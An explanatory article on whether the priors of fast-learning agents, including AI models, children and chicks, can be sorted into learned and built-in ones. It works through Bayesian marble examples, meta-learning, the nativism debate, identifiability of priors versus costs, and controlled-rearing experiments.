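# Learned and built-in priors in rapidly learning agents: can they be separated?

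## What are learned and built-in priors, and why do fast learners need them?

A prior is the weight a learner gives to each possibility before it sees the evidence at hand. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, and psychologists and AI researchers now use it for the expectations a child, an animal or a machine brings to a new problem. An agent that learns from a handful of examples needs strong priors, because a few examples are consistent with many conclusions. A child who hears one horse neigh will assume that horses in general neigh, although the evidence would be the same if this horse were unusual.

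Priors differ in where they come from. A built-in prior is one that evolution or a designer fixed before the agent's own experience began. A trained-in prior is one that designers instil by choosing the data or tasks a system trains on. A learned prior is one that the agent forms from its own earlier experience and carries over to new problems.

Asking whether learned and built-in priors can be separated means asking three questions. Where did a given prior come from? Could the available observations of the agent's behaviour, in principle, single out one explanation of that origin (what statisticians call identifiability)? Can someone change one kind of prior without disturbing the other? A yes to one does not settle the others. These questions matter to anyone auditing an agent, which means examining it to support claims about how it will behave. They matter more if the agent keeps learning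 after deployment and carries what it learns from task to task, which AI researchers call continual learning.

### How evidence changes a prior

Two more terms complete the basic vocabulary. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if a given hypothesis were true. The posterior is the set of weights that the learner holds once it has taken the data into account. Bayes' theorem connects them:

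P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is the data. P(h) is the prior, P(d | h) is the likelihood and P(h | d) is the posterior. P(d) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a biologist who has found a new insect species and measured three specimens, at 16, 12 and 15 cm. Suppose average lengths across insect species follow a bell curve centred on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The plain average of the three specimens is 14.3 cm. Bayes' theorem gives 13.8 cm, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 10 cm. The prior's share of the weight in the estimate is 31 per cent after one specimen,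 13 per cent after three and about 1.5 per cent after thirty.

A prior matters most when data are scarce, and a similar pattern appears in systems where nobody has explicitly specified a prior. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, briefly trained small language models (networks that predict the next word of a text) on one body of text, wiped everything tied to that text's vocabulary, and then trained the models on fresh English. At the peak of its lead, a model with earlier English training had about 30 per cent lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than a model that started from random weights. By 100 million words, the lead had fallen to about 4 per cent.

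Those models had a leaning, but nobody could read it off as a list of probabilities. The wider term for this is inductive bias, which means anything that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Two learners hear that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and have to guess another valid string. They give different answers, and the data do not favour either. One counts along the number line and guesses "3,4 -> 5". The other assumes that valid strings reuse the characters in the example and guesses "3,4 -> 3".

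A system can have an inductive bias that nobody intended. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) wanted an image network with no initial preference for sorting objects by shape. When texture was laid over the colours, even an untrained network with random weights grouped objects by shape, so they had to feed in texture through a separate input channel.

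A bias may also be hard or soft. A hard bias gives some hypotheses a prior probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise, since Bayes' theorem multiplies by the prior. A soft bias gives them a low but nonzero probability, so enough evidence can still favor them. According to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate over language models and linguistics, the biases of large neural networks look more like soft biases.

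### What a single marble can show

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman devised an example that Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) later turned into a calculation in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*. A stack holds many large bags of black and white marbles. Someone draws one marble from a new bag, and it is black. How likely is the next marble from that bag to be black?

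The learner does not know s, the share of black marbles in the bag. A convenient prior for s is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose height at each value of s is proportional to s^(a−1) × (1−s)^(b−1). The likelihood of drawing a black marble is s. After a black draw, multiplying the prior by s raises the first exponent by one, so the posterior is Beta(a+1, b). The average of Beta(a, b) is a/(a+b), so the chance that the next marble is black is (a+1)/(a+b+1). The values a and b act as counts of imaginary black and white marbles that the learner treats as already drawn.

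| a = b | Where the prior puts its weight | Chance that the next marble is black |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bags close to half and half | 0.52 |
| 1 | Every share equally | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | Somewhat more on lopsided bags | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | Bags almost entirely of one colour | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | Bags all but exclusively of one colour | 0.99 |

Before the draw, all five learners would have given the same forecast of 0.5 for the first marble. Their forecasts differ only after they see evidence, but the difference is large. A learner who starts with a = b = 1 has to draw ten black marbles in a row to reach the 0.92 that the learner with a = b = 0.1 reaches after one.

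Fast learning needs a strong prior that puts most of its weight on a few sharply different possibilities, so that one observation can nearly rule out some of them. The prior about bags in the top row of the table is also strong, but it makes learning very slow because it doesn't spread its weight this way.

But if the bag is half black and half white, a forecast of 0.92 is much further off than one of 0.67. Binz and colleagues cite a mathematical result from the 1990s showing that no learning algorithm beats any other on average over all possible problems. A fast learner is fast in the kind of world its prior fits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes the same point about language models. What a model can infer from a few examples depends on the range of tasks it has a prior for, and a procedure that suits one range may be wrong for another.

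### Built in, trained in, learned

Baby gazelles run shortly after birth, when they have had almost no data to learn from, so their priors about how to move are built in. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) contrasts them with a robot that learns to move its joints by trial and error.

Toddlers learn a prior that psychologists call the shape bias. By about 24 months, a child who hears a new name for a new object will extend it to objects of the same shape in preference to objects of the same colour or texture. This bias is useful because most of the things toddlers learn to name are grouped by shape.

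Training can produce the same bias. In 2002 the psychologist Linda Smith and colleagues held weekly play sessions with 17-month-olds and taught them names for four made-up kinds of object. The two examples of each kind had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. Kemp and colleagues report that the children then picked the shape match for a new name 70 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent in a second experiment, at an age when children do not normally do so. They take this as strong evidence that the ordinary shape bias is learned too. That seems plausible, but the experiment shows only that experience can produce the bias, not that it usually does. Feinman and Lake's work with networks supports the same limited conclusion. A simple network that began with almost no preference (it matched by shape 35 per cent of the time, by colour 33 and by texture 32) chose the shape match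 in 80 per cent of trials after training on three examples of each of four categories.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes prior-fitted networks, the clearest example of trained-in priors in AI. The designers write down a prior, generate artificial data sets from it, and train a network on them. The network then does something close to Bayesian inference on new, real data. Kemp and colleagues' marble model can instead learn its prior. With a fixed prior, the model gives the 0.75 in the table however many other bags it has seen. When it can revise its prior using a hyperprior (a prior over priors), seeing twenty earlier bags, each containing marbles of a single colour, raises the figure to 0.99.

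### Learned since when?

Whether a prior counts as learned or built in depends on where we start the agent's history. A language model starts as a network with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Pretraining on large amounts of text then gives it most of its abilities, and post-training shapes it into an assistant. All the finished model's leanings come from training if we start from the random weights, but they are already in place, and effectively built in, if we start from the next task a user gives it. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues point out that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from a network of the same design trained from scratch, and that some researchers therefore want to treat the two as different kinds of learner.

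Bayesian inference treats learned and built-in priors alike. Griffiths cites the saying that yesterday's posterior is today's prior. The probabilities that come out of one round of evidence go into the next, and the calculation is the same whether they came from data or from a designer. Fittschen and colleagues traced most of the head start their models got from earlier training on text to an induction circuit, a small mechanism that completes repeated patterns. After "a b c", for example, it predicts "c" the next time "b" comes up. They then wrote such a circuit by hand into a random network, guided by a few measurements of the trained one but copying none of its weights. After 30 million words of English, the hand-built version performed about as well as the network with earlier training, with a perplexity of 70.5 against 70.9, while a network with neither had a perplexity of 88.4.

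Animals raise the same difficulty. Evolution shaped whatever is innate in them through the successes and failures of their ancestors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012) notes that one could count this as learning from experience by the species rather than the individual. A similar question arises for AI models after deployment. A model whose weights no longer change can still pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, which AI researchers call in-context learning. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed, which is right for such a model if learning means changing its weights, but not if in-context learning counts.

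The labels "learned" and "built-in" are still usable. Biologists usually have an obvious place to draw the line for an animal, at conception or birth, but an AI system has at least three candidates (the random weights, the end of pretraining, and the day of release). Anyone who claims that a prior is built in needs to specify which one they mean.

### Learning to learn

Meta-learning is a kind of training that improves the starting point for learning. A fast inner loop learns a single task from a little data, while a slow outer loop runs over many tasks and adjusts how the inner loop learns. In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a popular version that Griffiths describes, the outer loop keeps one set of starting weights. For each task, the inner loop adjusts those weights by one small step in the direction that reduces the error. The outer loop then adds up the error that remains on all the tasks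 and changes the starting weights to reduce the total. The starting weights need to be a good place to learn from, even if they aren't good at any task themselves. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) identifies them with a learned prior.

The inner loop can learn without changing any weights. Binz and colleagues trained a network on measurements from many imaginary insect species until it could predict the next specimen of a new one. Its predictions came close to those of exact Bayesian inference, although its weights stayed fixed while it processed the new species and it contained no explicit prior. Such an inner loop can also have inductive biases that the outer loop lacks, as *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes, so knowing how engineers trained a network is not enough to predict how it will learn from a prompt. Griffiths suggests treating evolution as the outer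 loop and an individual life as the inner one. Binz and colleagues leave open how much of people's learning to learn comes from evolution and how much happens during development.

### Nativists and empiricists

Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether knowledge is innate or learned. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, describes a nativist about some body of knowledge as someone who holds that it belongs to the individual's initial state, or develops from that state without outside input. An empiricist holds that it comes from experience. The extremes are radical empiricists, who accept only perception and general-purpose learning as innate, and defenders of "massive modularity", who divide the mind into many special-purpose mechanisms, each the product of evolution. Many developmental psychologists now take a position in between, proposing a few inherited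 systems for things like objects, number and other agents, supplemented by a great deal of learning.

Nativists' main argument is the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that if children know something before they could have had the experience to learn it, that knowledge must be innate. Cain cites a 1985 experiment in which four-month-olds watched a screen swing up and hide a block. They looked longer when the screen then swung through the space where the block should have been. Nativists infer that the infants already had the concept of an object that persists out of sight. This argument depends on an accurate estimate of what four months of experience can teach, which is harder to make because learners can acquire some priors, like the shape bias, from very little data.

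Empiricists reply that their theory is simpler because it needs only one source of knowledge. Margolis and Laurence, in *In Defense of Nativism*, deny that either side deserves the benefit of the doubt, and think the evidence favours nativism. Colombo (2018), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, concludes that Bayesian models vindicate neither side but let both state their claims precisely. The success of AI does not settle the debate either. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, grants that it undermines one old argument, that nativism must be true because no workable account of learning exists. But one learning mechanism that works across many domains could still operate alongside inherited biases specific to each.

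The philosopher Robert Long applied the dispute to AI in 2024. For Long, a system is nativist if its initial state has features specific to particular domains, and empiricist if all those features are general. This differs slightly from the distinction between built-in and learned priors, because an engineer can build in something fairly general and a toddler can learn something as specific as the shape bias. Long asks whether human-level AI is possible without nativist design, and separately whether nativist design is the most practical route to it. Long finds the usual arguments that nativist design is necessary unconvincing, because they borrow from the poverty of the stimulus and AI systems often have far more data than a child. Evolution also produced human minds without anyone designing domain-specific machinery into the starting point. As for the most practical route, Long sees a trade-off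 between building machinery in and letting a system learn it, but thinks the record of the past decade favours learning from large amounts of data and computation.

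## Can the two kinds of prior be told apart in principle?

Long's question is about how to build a system. Working out which of a finished agent's priors came from its design and which came from its experience is a different problem. Whether that is possible depends on what we mean by telling them apart.

### Origin, behaviour and control

Someone can know where a prior came from even when its origin leaves no trace in behaviour. Fittschen and colleagues knew which of their language models had learned its induction circuit and which had been given one by hand, because they had made both. An outsider who saw only the two models' nearly equal scores would have had almost no evidence of which was which.

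Knowing where a prior came from is different from being able to change it. A teacher might weaken a child's shape bias by teaching names for things that share a colour, without finding out whether the bias was innate. An engineer may know exactly which training data gave a model a bias and still be unable to remove it without damaging other things the model learned from the same data.

A posterior may not show where a learner's beliefs came from, because it keeps the weights but not how the learner reached them. Many different histories can therefore lead to the same beliefs. *Learning What to See in a Changing World*, a study of visual perception, gives an example. Its model combines several prior expectations with depth information from the two eyes, and the predicted behaviour is the same whether this happens all at once or one step at a time.

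### Two agents and a stack of bags

Suppose two agents face Goodman's stack of marble bags. Agent A has a fixed prior, Beta(0.1, 0.1), under which nearly every bag is almost entirely one colour (the lopsided theory). Nothing it sees in one bag changes what it expects of the next. Agent B gives 99 per cent of its weight to the lopsided theory and 1 per cent to Beta(10, 10), under which bags are close to half and half (the even theory).

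Each agent draws one black marble from a new bag. A then forecasts a probability of 0.917 that the next marble will be black. B's forecast is 0.913, the average of the forecasts from its two theories (0.917 and 0.524), weighted 99 to 1. Drawing the black marble does not change B's weights, because its probability was 0.5 under both theories.

More tests of the same ordinary kind make the two agents harder to tell apart. Two marbles from the same bag match with probability 0.917 under the lopsided theory and 0.524 under the even theory, so a match multiplies B's odds on the lopsided theory by 1.75. After ten bags in which the two marbles match, the agents' forecasts agree to three decimal places.

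A mixed bag, with one black marble and one white, has a much larger effect. Its probability is 0.083 under the lopsided theory and 0.476 under the even theory, so it favours the even theory by a factor of 5.71. Three mixed bags favour the even theory by 5.71 cubed, or about 187, which is enough to overturn odds of 99 to 1 against it.

| Mixed bags seen so far | B's weight on the lopsided theory | B's forecast after one black marble from a new bag | A's forecast |
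|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.913 | 0.917 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.895 | 0.917 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.819 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.660 | 0.917 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.557 | 0.917 |

So surprising evidence can separate agents that ordinary tests cannot. An auditor would still have to ask for more than the likelier colour, since both agents would name black in every row of the table. The auditor could instead offer a bet that is worth taking only when the chance of black is above 0.8. After three mixed bags, A would accept the bet and B would refuse it.

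But the mixed bags show only whether a prior can still change, not where it came from. An agent C might begin with 53 per cent of its weight on the lopsided theory and then see eight matching bags, which would multiply its odds by 88 and bring that weight to 99 per cent. Although C learned most of its confidence and B was built with it, the two would make the same forecasts from then on, whatever marbles they saw. Agent A's origin is just as hard to determine, because an agent that learned Beta(0.1, 0.1) from thousands of bags and then had its learning switched off would behave exactly like A.

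Good records of an agent's evidence would let us tell the two kinds of prior apart. An agent's current odds equal its starting odds multiplied by the factor its evidence contributed. C's log of eight bags gives a factor of 88, so an auditor can divide C's current odds of 99 to 1 by 88 and recover starting odds of about 1.13 to 1. Without the log, the auditor can't recover the starting odds, because countless combinations of starting odds and evidence would produce 99.

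Even the contrast between a fixed prior and a revisable one depends partly on how we describe the agent. Kemp and colleagues point out that a conventional model, with no hyperprior, could make the same forecasts as their hierarchical model if it had the right joint prior over all the bags. That prior would be extremely complicated to write out directly, and it would link the bags, so that a marble from one changed the forecast for another. An observer who saw only the forecasts could not tell which model produced them.

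An early appearance also does not show that a prior is built in, because a child could learn abstract knowledge before the more concrete knowledge it seems to rest on. Kemp and colleagues gave their model two marbles from each of 32 bags. Twenty-two bags gave mixed pairs, five gave white pairs and five gave black pairs. The model became more certain about what bags in general were like than about the contents of any one bag, because it could use all 64 marbles to learn about bags in general but had only two from each bag. A child who hears many confusing sentences could learn a general fact about grammar in the same way, before understanding most of the sentences.

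### Why something is always built in

A learner with nothing built in could not learn anything, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show with a counting argument in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. We therefore can't avoid the problem of hidden history by using a learner whose leanings are all learned.

Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion rules (19^16) fit these three observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0. A learner that starts with equal weight on every rule therefore gives each answer a probability of 1/19, just as it did before it saw any data. Most people would instead guess that the rule turns 0 into 0. However, a compact formula can also give a different answer. The rule x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), taking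 the remainder after division by 19, fits all three observations and turns 0 into 9.

This is a simple form of the no-free-lunch theorem, the result from the 1990s that Binz and colleagues cite. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is wrong half the time.

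The computer scientist David Wolpert concluded from such results that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. That average gives every history the same weight, which amounts to assuming that past mornings carry no information about future ones. Under that assumption, it is unsurprising that no method does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert needed to justify the assumption and did not. They keep a weaker claim, that any method relying on data alone will do badly in some situation where another such method does well. This is enough for the present question, because a method that suits some situations and fails in others has an inductive bias. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses how a method's performance depends on the situation as an inner product between two lists of numbers, each with an entry for every rule the world might follow.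 Roughly, a learner does well to the extent that it favours the rules that actually occur.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to a learner that tries to get its bias from earlier problems, because learning to learn is itself a kind of learning. Even if each past problem had revealed a complete rule, the next rule could still be anything, and a learner with no initial preference would have no reason to expect one rule over another.

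They make the same point about evolution. Imagine an infinite population of creatures, each wired from birth with one of the number rules. A creature survives the day only if its rule gives the right answer for that day's number. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor handles those correctly. If all the rules were equally common in the original population, only one survivor in 19 will be right about a new number on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. For selection to produce creatures that generalise, some rules must have been more common at the start. In real biology some presumably were, since simple circuits are easier to assemble than complicated ones.

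Kemp and colleagues' model has the same limit. Its hyperprior could be learned from a prior one level up, but the modeller always has to supply the top level in advance. Kemp and colleagues would ideally add levels until the top one is simple or general enough that we can plausibly assume it is innate.

The top level may not matter much. In Kemp and colleagues' simulations, changing its setting made little difference to the overall pattern of forecasts. A few observations can offset even a strong starting bias. If Agent B had started with 99.99 per cent of its weight on the lopsided theory, it would have needed fewer than three extra mixed bags to reach the same state of doubt. Agent A is the exception because its bias against the even theory is hard, meaning that no amount of evidence can overturn it.

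The most ambitious attempt to find a neutral top level is Solomonoff induction, a method from 1964 that no computer can carry out exactly. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a proof that any behaviour, in any environment, counts as optimal for some choice of the machine that runs the programs. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) concludes more generally that every learning method, including deep neural networks, makes restrictive assumptions.

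Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the choice matters and propose measuring a program's length relative to everything the agent already has access to, such as its stored files and code. This seems a sensible standard for prediction, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of prior, because what the designer built in and what the agent learned both become part of the starting point.

A built-in bias can still be easy to find and replace. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that states the user's assumptions, so the user can change the assumptions and leave the rest of the procedure alone. The effects of such a change are harder to contain in an agent that has already learned something. An engineer can undo what B has learned by setting its weights back to 99 and 1, without changing anything built in. But changing what was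 built in also changes what B learns from the same experience. Had B started with half its weight on each theory, the same three mixed bags would have taken its forecast to 0.53 instead of 0.66.

### Priors and costs

So far the agents have reported their forecasts, but an observer usually sees only their actions, which depend on what they want as well as what they expect. In Bayesian decision theory, an agent computes a posterior and then chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. The observer therefore has to infer both the prior and the loss function from the action alone.

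Suppose two people throw beanbags at a target 10 metres away, and both aim at 9.5 metres. These throws alone can't show that they aim short for different reasons. One thrower expects targets to be about 8 metres away. If this prior is a bell curve with a variance of 3, and the thrower's visual estimate has a variance of 1, Bayes' theorem gives three quarters of the weight to what the thrower sees and a quarter to the prior, so the combined estimate is 9.5 metres. The other thrower has no expectation about distance and judges it to be 10 metres, but dislikes effort. If this thrower chooses the aim a that minimises (a − s)² + 0.053a², where s is the distance to the target, the best aim is 10 divided by 1.053, or about 9.5 metres.

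If dimmer light raises the variance of what they see from 1 to 3, the thrower with the prior trusts eyesight less, gives it and the prior equal weight, and aims at 9 metres. The thrower who dislikes effort still aims at 9.5 on average, because poor light doesn't make throwing more tiring.

Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with simulated data in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*. In one set of simulations, overshooting carried a larger penalty than undershooting. The simulated people fell short of the target, and the throws alone did not show whether this was due to a prior favouring near targets or to the penalty for overshooting. Across 100 data sets, supplying the true value of one made the estimate of the other more accurate. In another simulation, with a penalty on effort, 45 trials at each of two levels of visual noise gave good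 estimates of both the prior and the penalty. Ninety trials at a single level gave more uncertain estimates and made the two harder to separate.

Real data can be just as ambiguous. Straub and colleagues also fitted their model to data from people throwing beanbags, sliding a virtual puck and pushing with a given force. One beanbag thrower overshot near targets and undershot far ones, which is what a prior centred on the middle of the range would produce. In the force task, their estimate of one person's prior varied greatly with the cost function they assumed.

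Mathematical results are more encouraging than these examples suggest. Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, show that a researcher who knows the cost function can recover the prior from behaviour under broad conditions. If the cost function is unknown, its effects can be mistaken for those of a prior, but responses at several noise levels resolve the ambiguity. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* reaches a similar conclusion and contrasts it with earlier, more pessimistic research.

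But a quantity can be identifiable in principle and still be very hard to estimate. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) developed a way to assess the choices of decision makers, including language models, and found that beliefs and values trade off against each other in the estimates. Helzner then added choices that do not depend on the agent's beliefs, which in theory isolate its values. With a realistic number of choices, the range of uncertainty about those values narrowed by less than 1 per cent. An auditor therefore has to check whether an experiment that could separate beliefs from values in principle would do so with the data available.

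Changing the payoffs is another way to separate the prior from the costs. If the prior stays the same while the costs change, whatever stays constant in behaviour is more likely to reflect the prior. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour across gain and loss* reports an experiment in which people made choices in one task about gains and another about losses. A model with a single prior for both tasks fitted the choices better than a model with a separate prior for each. In *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar (2012) asked people to reproduce time intervals, and changed both how often different intervals came up and how they scored errors.

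An odd answer may also come from bad arithmetic. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* describes how hard it is to separate mistakes in the calculation from a prior that someone has learned or remembered wrongly. One solution is to tell the subject the prior. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalysed experiments in which the experimenter secretly picked one of two bingo cages by a method such as rolling a die, drew balls from it, and asked people which cage the balls came from. The subjects knew the odds of each cage being picked and the mix of balls inside. Mu and colleagues also gave these problems to versions of ChatGPT and read the written reasoning. GPT-3.5 often left out the prior, while GPT-4 generally applied Bayes' theorem but made mistakes in the algebra. Both faults lead to wrong answers but need different corrections. The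 method works only for priors that an experimenter supplies, so it does not measure those an agent already has.

An agent may have learned only a response, with no separate prior to adjust. For example, someone can learn by trial and error to aim slightly short without representing either the usual distance or the cost of missing. In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) tested for this by switching people between different prior–cost pairs that call for exactly the same behaviour. Someone who had learned only the response would have no reason to change, while someone who stored the prior and the cost separately would have to relearn both and might temporarily drift from that behaviour. The results supported separate priors and costs when people judged time intervals, but not when they adapted their movements to a rotated view.

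### Crossing design with experience

Identifying an agent's prior does not show whether it was learned or built in. To find out, an experimenter has to give agents of the same design different experiences and agents of different designs the same experience. Biologists vary experience by rearing animals in unusual conditions. AI researchers can vary it more easily, because they can train two identical copies of a network on different data.

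In their marble simulations, Kemp and colleagues gave a model with a fixed prior and a model with a hyperprior each of two histories. One history was twenty bags of a single colour each, and the other was twenty mixed bags in which about a quarter of the marbles were black. Only the model with the hyperprior made different predictions after the two histories. After drawing one black marble from a new bag, it predicted that the bag was almost entirely black if the earlier bags had been uniform, but mostly white if they had been mixed.

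Agents A and B give the same kind of result in numbers. These are their forecasts after one black marble from a new bag:

| | After three matching bags | After three mixed bags |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Agent B | 0.916 | 0.660 |

B's 0.66 cannot be divided into a part due to design and a part due to experience, because the effect of each depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Mixed bags change an agent's prediction only if it was designed to learn from them, and B's design makes a difference only after it has seen mixed bags. An experimenter who used only matching bags would conclude that design hardly matters, while one who used only mixed bags would find that it has a large effect. One who studied only agent A would conclude that experience has no effect. A claim that a prior is "70 per cent learned" therefore describes the particular mix of agents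 and histories in the study, and may not hold for another mix. The full table is still useful because it shows what each agent will do after each history.

An experimenter who has only one existing agent can't fill in the whole table. They can vary what the agent sees from now on, and if the agent is software, they can copy it first and give each copy different experiences. But they can't change the agent's past, or any effect that past has already had on which things it learns more easily.

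Kemp and colleagues report that Larissa Samuelson tried in 2002 to teach one group of children an early shape bias and another group an early bias towards material. Only the shape bias took hold. Children may be born readier to learn about shape, or they may have learned that readiness from the names for things they had presumably heard before they reached the laboratory. Kemp and colleagues add that more training might have produced the material bias too.

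## How are inherited and learned priors separated in animals?

Samuelson's toddlers had months of unrecorded experience before they came to the laboratory, but a newly hatched chick has had much less. In a method called controlled rearing, biologists control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches to try to separate its inherited priors (the built-in priors that evolution supplied) from the ones it learns.

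### Raising an animal without the experience

Experimenters deprive an animal of one kind of experience, then test whether it behaves as if it had had that experience. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) mentions monkeys raised without seeing faces. They preferred faces the first time they saw any, so the preference can't have come from looking at faces.

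Such experiments are hard to do with primates because ethical and practical constraints prevent researchers from keeping infants away from light or company until the test (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015, *Origins of Knowledge*). In rodents, the visual cortex does not mature normally in the dark, so a dark-reared mouse that fails a visual test may see poorly rather than lack the prior.

Chicks avoid most of these difficulties. They are precocial, meaning they move around and feed themselves soon after hatching, so a day-old chick can show a preference by walking towards one object rather than another. Human newborns can make few movements that show what they expect, and by the time they can make more, they have months of experience. Chicks also imprint, which means they become attached to the first conspicuous object they see and follow it. In nature the object is usually the mother hen, but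 an experimenter can substitute a plastic tube or an image on a screen.

Automation allows stricter control over what an animal experiences. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes experiments in which each chick grew up with a single virtual object, while a computer presented the images and recorded the chick's behaviour day and night for up to two weeks. The chicks recognised objects with ordinary surfaces but failed to recognise line drawings of the same objects. So a skill that appears within days of hatching can still depend on what the animal has seen.

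Some priors are learned before hatching. Ducklings hear their own calls while still in the egg, and Versace and Vallortigara describe work by Gilbert Gottlieb showing that this small amount of experience produces a preference for the calls of their own species. An experimenter who counted experience only from hatching would mistake that preference for an inherited one. Visual experience is easier to control because eggs can develop in complete darkness.

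Biologists can also replace an animal's early experience instead of removing it. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows with tunnels of very different length and complexity. Zador reports that mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents, which rules out learning from the mother who raised them. Effects of the womb remain possible because fostering begins after birth, although it is hard to see how the womb could provide information about tunnel design.

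### Chicks and hollow tubes

Eight-month-old babies are surprised when an object that moves by itself turns out to be hollow, as if they expected living things to have insides. But by that age they have spent a lot of time with their parents and may have learned this. *Naïve Chicks Prefer Hollow Objects* (Versace, Schill and colleagues, 2016) used chicks to test whether such an expectation could be inherited. Chicks that have never seen an animal prefer things that look or move like one. If they also inherited the expectation that animals have insides, they should approach a filled object before a hollow one.

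The eggs hatched in darkness, in separate boxes where the chicks could hear but not see or touch each other. When a chick was about a day old, the experimenters put it in the middle of a white box a metre long, with an orange plastic tube at each end. One tube was open and the other had a white cap. They filmed the chick for six minutes and noted which end it went to first and how long it spent at each. Each chick was tested once. Of the 162 chicks in the main experiment, 109 had stayed in the dark until the test, and 53 had spent time in the light without seeing anything like the tubes.

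The chicks did the opposite of what Versace and colleagues had predicted. The test statistic they report implies that 100 of the 162 went to the open tube first, a split that chance would produce about three times in a thousand. The dark-reared and light-reared chicks did not differ. Further tests, on other chicks, looked for the reason:

| Choice | Chicks | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| Open or white-capped tube, 4 cm wide | 162 | Open, 100 |
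| Open or white-capped tube, 2.5 cm wide | 31 | Open, 27 |
| Open tubes, 4 cm or 2.5 cm wide | 83 | No clear preference |
| White-capped or black-capped tube | 27 | Black-capped, 24 |
| Open or black-capped tube | 40 | Black-capped, 32 |

(The counts follow from the published statistics.)

A chick can hide in the wider tube but not in the narrower one. Chicks liked narrow open tubes too and showed no preference for the wide one, so they were probably not looking for somewhere to hide. They also preferred a black cap to a real opening. The chicks may therefore have inherited something simpler than a liking for hollow objects, perhaps a tendency to approach things with a dark middle. Versace and colleagues interpret the dark middle as a cue to depth.

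Versace and colleagues then had three groups of chicks spend their first day with an open tube, a capped tube, or a tube whose ends they could not see. In the last group, 43 of 64 chicks went to the open tube first, much like chicks with no experience of tubes. Chicks that had imprinted on a capped tube showed no clear preference, which suggests that one day of experience can cancel the inherited preference. But chicks that had imprinted on an open tube showed no clear preference either, and it is hard to see why that experience would make them like open tubes less. The time the chicks spent at each end did not differ reliably between the three groups. The evidence that chicks inherit the preference is therefore stronger than the evidence about how experience changes it.

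### Light from above

A more famous case is the assumption that light comes from above. A grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. The image is the same either way, so anyone who sees a definite shape is relying on a prior about where the light is.

In 1970 Wayne Hershberger reported that chickens raised in cages lit from below still behaved as though light came from above. Hershberger concluded that this assumption was probably innate rather than learned. *Effectiveness of shading and linear perspective cues in eliciting three-dimensional perception*, a 2025 study of dogs, still cites the result as evidence for that conclusion.

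The experiment does show that chickens need no experience of overhead light to act as if they expected it, and that growing up with light from below did not reverse the assumption. The same may not be true of people. Colombo reviews experiments in which experience shifts their assumption. In one, by Wendy Adams and colleagues, adults judged whether shaded shapes were bumps or dents, and at first assumed that the light was roughly overhead. They then practised on shapes that appeared to be lit from the side, and felt each shape after judging it, which confirmed that the light was at the side. When they went back to the original images, their assumption had shifted towards the side and they saw some of the shapes differently. The shift also carried over to another task, in which they judged which side of an object was lighter. *Learning to Use Illumination Gradients as an Unambiguous Cue* likewise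 found that people learn new assumptions about the lighting of a scene after very little training.

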